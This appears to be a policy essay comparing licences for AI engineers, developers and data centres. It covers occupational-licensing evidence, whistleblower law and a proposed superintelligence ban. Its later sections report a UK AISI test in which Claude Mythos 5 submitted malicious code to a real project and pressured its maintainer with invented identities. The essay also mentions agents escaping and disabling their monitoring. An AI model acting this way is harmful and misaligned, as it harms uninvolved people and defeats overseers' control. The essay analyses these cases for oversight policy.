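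Deferring to custom works badly when the custom is poor. If every leading developer tested its models badly, an engineer who did the same would have a good defence. A court that followed Hand's approach could still find that engineer negligent.

Sharma also proposes a way to assign responsibility in large teams, based on the 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer who had approved an unsafe design change by telephone argued that each engineer was responsible for only part of the work. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers decided that the engineer who put their seal on the final design was responsible for all of it. Missouri later revoked two engineers' licences. Similarly, whoever gave final approval to an AI product would be responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests.

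Finally, Sharma argues that licensing people is better for competition than licensing companies, because licensed engineers could leave and start their own firms. That is probably true in medical software, but an engineer leaving a frontier developer would need billions of dollars' worth of chips as well as a licence.

### Oaths and voluntary certificates

A witness mentioned Sharma's paper at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*. TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* makes a milder proposal, a "Hinton Oath" to give young engineers a sense of belonging to something larger than their employer. An oath might influence some people's consciences, but nobody loses a job for breaking one unless a law or contract provides for it.

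In *Will AI Engineering Become a True Profession?*, Ambler supports the idea but notes that AI engineering lacks, among other things, a recognised governing organisation and an agreed body of knowledge. Ambler suggests it might take a catastrophe to change this, as the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge encouraged higher standards in civil engineering.

Some voluntary certificates already exist. Amazon's cloud business launched one for machine learning engineers in 2024. Its examination gave 28 per cent of the marks for preparing data, 26 per cent for developing models, 22 per cent for deploying them, and 24 per cent for monitoring, maintenance and security. Many questions are about Amazon's products. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers a certificate in AI laws and risk management. These examinations may help an employer choose staff, but they don't test whether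 someone can find a dangerous ability in a new model or prevent an AI agent from escaping.

### The licence that few software engineers wanted

Texas became the first American state to license software engineers in 1998, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (2018). At first, people with enough experience could qualify without an examination. Texas ended that route in 2006, and until 2013 candidates had to take an examination in another branch of engineering.

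In 1999, the council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers, concluding that it was premature and would not make software more reliable. The ACM's advisers thought nobody yet knew which practices would reliably produce safe software, so a licence might give the public false confidence. They also objected that the general engineering examination covered subjects such as chemistry, which few programmers had studied.

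Other engineering societies carried on, and a national software examination began in 2013. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the licensing examinations that states use, counted 81 candidates in five sittings. Only 19 people registered for the April 2018 sitting. In one set of NCEES results, 16 people took the software examination for the first time, compared with 1,608 for electrical power. NCEES must review any examination that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings, and it withdrew the software examination after April 2019.

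Fewer than one in 10,000 of the more than a million software developers in the United States took the examination. IEEE-USA, which had helped to develop it, says one obstacle was that candidates first had to pass the general engineering examination. A bigger reason was probably that hardly anyone needed the licence. Many states exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products, as almost everyone writing software at Google or Microsoft does.

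The low numbers are therefore weak evidence against a compulsory licence, but they suggest that neither employers nor engineers thought the qualification was worth much. Frontier developers' engineers also work on their employers' products, so a licensing law with the usual exemption for such work would cover almost none of them.

The engineering regulator in Alberta, Canada, asked a court to stop Jobber, an Edmonton software company, from calling unlicensed staff "software engineers". The judge refused in November 2023 because he found that the staff were not practising engineering as the law defined it and saw no harm to the public that would justify an order. The provincial government soon changed the law to let technology workers use the title. An AI regulator would need a much clearer definition of machine learning engineering before it could bar unlicensed people from doing it.

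### Pay, supply and quality

Economists have good evidence on how occupational licensing affects pay and employment, because American states often license different jobs. In a 2023 article in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared occupations that some states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing raises wages by 15 per cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent, but cuts employment by 29 per cent. They put the combined loss to workers and consumers at about 12 per cent of the value they would otherwise have got from the occupation. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared areas on either side of state borders and found that licensing reduced the supply of workers by 17 to 27 per cent.

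The evidence on quality is more mixed. Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied more than a million requests for home improvement work on an online platform and found that stricter licensing laws were associated with higher prices but not with more satisfied customers. Joshua Angrist and Jonathan Guryan found that compulsory tests for schoolteachers raised pay without attracting better-qualified teachers.

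Licensing midwives seems to have worked better. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues compared states and cities that introduced midwife licences at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that the licences reduced deaths among mothers by about 7 per cent. By then, doctors knew a good deal about preventing infection, so midwives had useful things to learn and be tested on.

For AI, the effect on pay would be manageable. If a developer had 3,000 technical staff earning an average of $500,000, a 15 per cent rise would cost $225 million a year, about what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in two days. Losing staff could matter more. In Tadepalli's equation for software progress, cutting research labour by 29 per cent would slow progress by about 17 per cent. The actual slowdown would probably be much smaller, because few people would give up such a well-paid job to avoid an examination.

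Sharma argues that stories about pointless licences for hair braiders don't discredit licensing in general, and that even its critics accept it where customers can't judge quality for themselves. Customers can't judge the safety of a frontier model, but an examination wouldn't necessarily identify the people who can.

### What an examination could test

Bryan Choi, another law professor, doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard, because the field is young and its experts don't agree on standards. Sharma thinks this is a reason to create the profession, since licensing would force the experts to write standards. Sharma also points out that doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work.

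Frontier developers have only a small number of models to learn from, and each new one may behave differently from the last, whereas doctors can at least compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't. Standards could also take too long to write. Experts who started a six-year project like the psychiatric manual at the end of 2020, before ChatGPT existed, would be finishing about now.

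A national examination could still cover some narrower skills, such as protecting model weights, keeping honest test records and spotting common mistakes like letting test answers leak into the training data. This would be useful, but developers could instead teach these skills in a compulsory course, as American pathogen laboratories do.

Large teams make it hard to hold one engineer responsible. Google's 2023 report on its first Gemini models named more than 1,000 contributors. One person might choose the data, another design the rewards and a third run the tests, and the danger might come from the combination of their work. Sharma's rule would settle who was legally responsible, but the signer still couldn't check everyone's work. A structural engineer can calculate whether a walkway will hold a crowd, but there is no similar calculation for whether a model will try to escape from a sandbox.

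AI researchers and engineers often change employers. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited at least ten researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic within weeks. A portable certificate would suit this market better than one modelled on the American nuclear reactor operator's licence, which lapses when the operator leaves the company. A ban on an engineer would apply at any American developer, though not necessarily abroad.

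### When AI writes the code

AI systems now write most of the leading developers' code, which makes it harder to say who is doing the licensed work. A manager with no training in machine learning can describe an experiment in ordinary language and have AI agents write and run it. Licensing only the people who write training code would exclude that manager, but extending the requirement to everyone who directs agents could cover most of the company.

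AI also does more and more of the research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

One response is to require a licensed engineer to review what the agents produce, but this would take many engineers. If a developer's agents made 40,000 changes to its code each working day, and each change took ten minutes to review, the reviews would take about 6,700 hours a day, or the full time of more than 800 engineers. If the law covered only the 1 per cent of changes most important to safety, eight or nine engineers would be enough. However, someone would have to identify those changes correctly, and an agent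 might disguise a change that disabled its own monitoring. According to California's attorney general, agents working inside OpenAI have already been able to disable monitoring.

The skills worth testing would change as well. An engineer who relies on agents needs to know less about programming but be better at noticing when an agent's report is wrong. Nobody has much experience testing people on this, and an exam written for one generation of agents might be out of date for the next.

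As agents do more of the engineering work, a required signature would work better than a general licence. The law could allow only a named human to approve a large training run or declare a sandbox sealed, however much of the work the agents had done. The signer would need independent tests of the agents' work, because a summary written by the same agents would be poor evidence.

### Refusing an order

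Supporters of licensing say it would protect engineers as well as restrict them. A hospital can't make doctors see twice as many patients if that would force them to commit malpractice. Sharma argues that if the profession banned publishing the weights of highly capable models, Meta couldn't order its engineers to publish them. It also couldn't easily replace any who refused, because the same rule would bind every other licensed engineer.

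Certification works best when the profession's rules are clear. An engineer whose manager wanted to cut a safety test from four weeks to two would have little to cite if the profession had no standard for how long the test should take. Licensed professionals also sometimes go along with their clients, as the licensed accountants at Arthur Andersen did when they approved Enron's misleading accounts.

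AI weakens the engineer's position further. An engineer's refusal to do a task achieves little if the company can give the task to an AI agent. It matters much more if the law requires a human signature.

Engineers could have a right to refuse unlawful work without being licensed. American law already protects nuclear industry employees from dismissal for refusing to take part in something that breaks nuclear safety law, provided they have told their employer why. The protection covers maintenance workers as well as licensed reactor operators. Congress could give employees of AI developers the same right, but there would first have to be AI safety rules that an order could violate.

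### Whistleblowers and open letters

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. The letter followed news that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, at the risk of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI had by then said it would not enforce those promises.

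California's SB 53 now protects some engineers who report dangers. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, as long as the employee has reasonable cause to believe it exists. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally and give the person who reports monthly updates. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a falsified test would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

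A regulator could extend such protection to all staff and contractors without deciding who counts as an engineer. It would cost far less than a licence and could alert the regulator to problems that an inspector might miss, but it would not stop firms from hiring incompetent or dishonest people.

Employees can also act together. In 2018, thousands of Google staff signed a letter opposing the company's work analysing drone footage for the American military, and Google decided not to renew the contract. More recently, TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly 1,000 employees of the two companies had urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. They did not need licences to object, and a large group is harder to replace than one engineer.

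The biggest recent letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The total had passed 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), and Willison (2026) later put it at 1,324.

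The letter's signatories asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They didn't report wrongdoing or pledge in the letter to refuse any work. Nor were they defying management, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a supportive statement from OpenAI.

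The letter shows that many people at these companies think competition could make it hard for any one developer to slow down alone. A personal licence would do little about that, because companies would still compete even if an engineer refused to work on a faster model. By contrast, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the escape had forced the company to pause its own model training. Only someone with authority over the company could have made that decision.

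### Prison under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A law can also punish individuals without licensing them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, people who break or evade the bill's prohibitions would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

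*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. After that, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department. The bill combines a licence for the developer with criminal penalties for individuals, but it doesn't appear to require engineers to pass an examination or hold a certificate.

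Prison can deter engineers who couldn't pay a large fine, but they need to know which work is illegal. Under the proposal Reason describes, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, and the penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. One of the traits is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say today's models can already automate research, so by their account an engineer could commit a crime by continuing to work on an existing model. That is far from the clear standard of care that Polinsky and Shavell wanted before the state punished employees.

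Some of the people at risk support the bill anyway. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, names a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind among its endorsers, and says it is unlikely to pass Congress. If Congress ever takes up the idea, a narrower offence of knowingly falsifying a safety test or hiding a dangerous result from the regulator would be easier for engineers to understand and for prosecutors to prove.

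## The three options tested on the same cases

The table compares the three licences on five invented cases and one real one. For each case it shows, in this order, whether the licensee would have known about the danger, whether the licensee could have stopped it, and whether the regulator could have punished the licensee.

The table assumes only one kind of licence is in force at a time. Under a facility licence, data centre operators must secure large sites and report their biggest customers. Under a developer licence, developers must protect and test their models. Under an engineer licence, certified engineers must approve large training runs, releases and tests of dangerous abilities, and staff who can copy model weights must pass a background check. In the first two cases, the danger is that a developer skips a required safety test and lets its staff use the model anyway.

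| Case | Data centre operator | Developer | Certified engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer trains in its own data centre | Yes / Yes / No | Yes / Yes / Yes | Perhaps / Perhaps / Yes |
| A developer rents from several providers in several countries | No / Partly / No | Yes / Yes / Yes | Perhaps / Perhaps / If within reach |
| A small team reaches a dangerous capability with little compute | Not covered | Not covered | Perhaps / Yes / If discovered |
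| An employee steals model weights | Perhaps / Perhaps / If careless | Perhaps / Perhaps / If careless | Perhaps / Perhaps / Yes |
| Someone misuses a model whose weights are public | No / No / No | Perhaps / Only before release / If it broke a release rule | Perhaps / Only before release / If they broke a release rule |
| A British government body loses control of a model during a test | No / Yes, if told / No | Not in time / Partly / Doubtful | Perhaps / Yes / Only if the rules cover testers |

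### Developers that own or rent their chips

In the first case, the data centre operator is also the developer, so it knows about the skipped test. But the regulator can't punish the company for skipping it under a licence that covers only security and customer records. Adding a duty to test models would turn the facility licence into a developer licence, and the duty would no longer apply if the company trained its next model in another operator's data centre.

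Suppose the developer in the second case rents 20,000 chips from each of five providers, and two of them are in the regulator's country. If the regulator cut off those two, the developer would still have 60,000 chips. At the speeds assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 48 days instead of 29, so the regulator could delay the run but not stop it. A developer licence would cover the whole run, as long as the firm had offices, staff or customers in the country. Engineers at a foreign subsidiary might not need a certificate.

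An engineer in either case might not know that the developer had skipped the test, and the company might replace one who refused to sign.

### Small teams, thieves and public weights

If algorithms keep improving as fast as assumed earlier, two years after a model is trained with 10²⁶ operations, a team with 500 chips could match it in about five months. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip per hour, the training run would cost about $4 million, far below a $1 billion spending threshold.

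None of the three licences deals well with this case. The rules for engineers could still apply, because they need not depend on the size of the project, but a regulator can't check the certificates of a team it doesn't know exists. Rules wide enough to cover every small team would also cover many harmless researchers, and Sharma's proposal exempts academic and open-source work.

Theft is easier to prevent. The weights of a model with a trillion one-byte parameters fill a terabyte. A thief could copy them in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limited the data leaving the servers that store the weights to 10 gigabytes a day, copying them would take 100 days, which would give someone time to notice.

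The developer can set such a limit, and the data centre operator may notice unusual traffic or catch someone carrying a drive out. The regulator should punish either of them only for poor protection, since even a careful firm can employ a thief. The thief already faces prison, as former Google engineer Linwei Ding did, so losing a certificate adds little to the penalty. Vetting might keep some thieves out, but nobody can recall a copy once it has left the building.

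Before a model's weights are published, the developer can test whether outsiders could remove its safeguards, and an engineer can refuse to approve publication. Afterwards, a data centre operator can't normally tell which model a customer is running. If the developer is abroad and sells nothing in the regulator's country, the regulator can't act before release either.

### The UK test of July 2026

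The real case involves the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026, it gave seven models a hacking exercise that required finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the most the models could do.

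In ten of the runs, AI agents acted against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations.

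The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security team didn't notice until 28 July, when general monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. It had no system for watching this kind of test as it happened.

Anthropic wasn't running the test. It had never seen a model aim this kind of social engineering at real people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). But it had records of related problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real systems from test environments built by an outside partner. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. If Anthropic had searched those records earlier, it might have warned AISI about leaving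 the internet connection open.

### When someone could have intervened

AISI could have prevented the attack with tighter network controls. It had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it admitted it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Mistakes in the instructions also led the model to believe, in several runs, that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. These mistakes don't fully explain the attacks, because some happened when the model had the instructions it needed.

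Anthropic said the safeguards on Fable 5, its public model, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. It could perhaps have insisted that AISI keep some of them on, although that would have made the test a less accurate measure of what the model could do.

Later experiments suggest that the timing of any intervention mattered greatly. Anthropic replayed the incident many times without real internet access. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from an early point, but in 13 per cent when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. When a similar edit was made after the attack had begun, the model stopped in only 5 per cent of replays.

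In AISI's own study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found the same persistence. They resumed the exercise from just before the model submitted its malicious code, using a summary of its work so far. They added up to 16 statements to the summary making clear that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of the 25 replays, although it usually said, when asked separately, that this would harm a real person. When the summary also included an instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in three of 25 replays.

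Approval before the test began would therefore have been much more useful than a warning halfway through. The problem also extended beyond one developer. In a wider set of simulated exercises, six of the eight models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested sometimes tried to attack outsiders.

The investigators suspected that training had favoured reasoning that let a model finish its task, whether or not the reasoning was sound. They couldn't confirm this because they lacked details of how the developers trained their models. Anthropic cooperated with the investigation, but a regulator that licensed developers could have demanded those details.

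### Who would have held the licence

The Record reported that this incident and similar ones had raised questions about liability. Licensing data centres would not have resolved them, because the exercise probably used far too little computing power for an operator to report, and the operator would have had no reason to inspect it.

Under a developer licence, the regulator could have asked Anthropic what it told AISI about Mythos 5 and whether it checked AISI's controls. But AISI chose the exercise, opened the internet connection and had the power to stop the runs. Punishing Anthropic for AISI's choices would do little to make AISI more careful. It would also give Anthropic a good reason to demand control over the test, and AISI's results are useful partly because Anthropic doesn't control the testing.

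A required signature might have worked better, because someone at AISI would have had to approve open internet access for these particular models. That could have prompted the review that AISI later said it should have done sooner. But that person would have worked for the government, so a rule for developers' staff would not have applied.

Requiring a licence from anyone who runs a frontier model with its safeguards off could close the gap. Governments do license their own bodies. The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* mentions licences for federally owned research reactors, and the American pathogen programme applied to the Army's laboratory at Dugway. Fining a government body mostly moves public money around, so suspending its permission to run such tests would be a better penalty.

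AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its own riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. By 1 October, AISI was ready to resume most of its testing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped, but AISI did not mention needing anyone's approval to restart.

AISI also published its first account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. A harsh penalty might have made it less willing to do so. But voluntary action depends on testers being open, and others may be less open than AISI was.

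AISI would be an awkward choice to issue these licences, so Britain would need a separate regulator. AISI would have to license itself, and it states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to impose requirements on developers.

### What supervision would cost

The NRC's budget gives a rough idea of how many people licensing requires. For the 2027 financial year, the NRC asked for 2,606 staff, including 1,276 for 95 operating power reactors and 29 smaller facilities. It assigned 280 staff to inspect the power reactors, or about three for each. Licence holders would pay about 85 per cent of the agency's $892 million budget through fees.

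The next table applies some of these figures to AI. The assumptions are three inspectors for each data centre, ten for each developer (as suggested earlier), and two days of an assessor's time each year for each of 10,000 engineers.

| Licence | Number of holders | Inspectors or assessors | Hardest people to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | At least 99 large sites | About 300 | Experts in physical and network security |
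| Developers | Five to ten | 50 to 100 | People who can judge safety tests |
| Engineers | Perhaps 10,000 | About 90 | People who can write and mark the examination |

The data centre figure is probably too high. The 99 sites are not all in one country, and inspectors would mainly check security and records, which takes less work than inspecting a reactor. If each inspector could cover two sites, 50 inspectors would be enough. The engineer figure would fall even further if only those who sign needed a certificate. With 30 signers at each of ten developers, three assessors could do the work.

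Inspectors are only part of the cost. For every reactor inspector, the NRC has about 4.6 staff working on operating reactors, including lawyers, researchers and people who review applications. At that ratio, a regulator with 100 inspectors at AI developers would need about 460 staff. At $500,000 each, as assumed earlier, they would cost about $230 million a year, compared with $50 million for the inspectors alone.

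Finding qualified people would probably be harder than finding the money. If ten developers split the bill equally, each would pay $23 million, about what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in five hours. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models across the EU, had more than 125 staff in 2025, but these included lawyers and administrators. Developers, outside evaluators and AISI also want to hire people who can tell whether a safety test is any good. A data centre regulator could recruit from a larger pool, including people who already audit banks and cloud companies.

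### One combined scheme

A government could combine the three approaches without requiring everyone to hold a full licence. The developer would hold the main licence. Compute providers would check and report the developer's use of chips, named managers would sign the important decisions, and the regulator would vet the few people who could do the most damage alone.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, using 60,000 chips from one provider and 40,000 from another. It sends the regulator its plans for testing and security, with the names of the managers responsible for each. The regulator approves the run and gives it a reference number. Both providers confirm the number with the regulator before they supply the chips.

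The run should take about 70 million chip-hours. Each provider sends its billing records to the regulator, which adds them up. If the developer declared only 55 million chip-hours but the records totaled 70 million, the regulator would ask about the other 15 million, which would be enough for a second run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

When training ends, the manager responsible for testing must sign off on the model before staff use it for important work. The manager has to see the test results, and any refusal to sign off goes to the regulator. Only vetted people can copy the weights or switch off monitoring, and this rule also covers the providers' technicians. Most of the developer's engineers need no certificate.

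If the developer breaks the rules, the regulator can delay its next run. In an emergency, it can order both providers to cut off the chips.

### Duties that overlap or disappear

A scheme with this many parties could easily duplicate work. The developer, a provider and an outside tester might all report the same incident, and the regulator might count it three times. A technician who works for both providers might need two background checks.

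It is more dangerous when each party leaves the work to another. The developer might expect its provider to watch for large data transfers, while the provider assumes the developer's software does so. Cloud companies also sell access to other firms' models, so the cloud company and the model's developer might each rely on the other to spot a customer planning an attack. Even two licensed people in the same room can make this mistake, as the senior operators at the Byron nuclear plant did when both left the control room.

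The law could prevent much of this by naming a lead licensee. The developer would be responsible for every duty connected with an unpublished model unless the regulator had recorded that duty's transfer to someone else. The developer could pay a provider to guard the weights, but it would still have to monitor data transfers if the agreement didn't mention them.

The provider would still be liable for its own failures, such as falsifying its records or ignoring an alarm, and the regulator could punish it as well as the developer. Otherwise, a provider might take less care, knowing the developer would be blamed, much as one firm can cut its own effort in the model by Laufer and colleagues.

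In the July test, the rule would have required Anthropic and AISI to agree in advance who was responsible for containing the model. AISI was the better choice because it controlled the internet connection. Anthropic would have kept the duty to disclose any dangerous behaviour it knew about. If they had recorded no transfer, Anthropic would have been responsible for the open connection too, so it would have had a strong reason to agree on containment before handing over the model.

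The default needs a limit once weights are public. The developer can answer for its decision to publish them, but it can't supervise everyone who downloads a copy.

### The case for a single target

A government might still do better to license only developers. There are few of them, and they have the most information and control in the first two cases. Assigning officials to check providers' paperwork or engineers' certificates leaves fewer to examine what developers do. If only developers are licensed, they also can't escape blame by saying that a licensed provider or engineer was supposed to do the work.

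The developer could pass duties on through its contracts. British regulators took this approach with TSB, holding the bank responsible for supervising its technology supplier. An AI developer could refuse to rent from a provider that wouldn't allow security inspections.

The data centre would be the better single target for oversight between rival governments, since counting chips requires less trust than relying on a rival's test records.

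Within one country, the main weakness of relying on the developer alone is that it might lie. Contracts don't help when the developer wants to hide a training run, because a compute provider with no legal duty to report the run would risk losing a valuable customer by doing so. A law requiring providers to send billing records to the regulator would make the run much harder to hide, without requiring a licence for the data centre.
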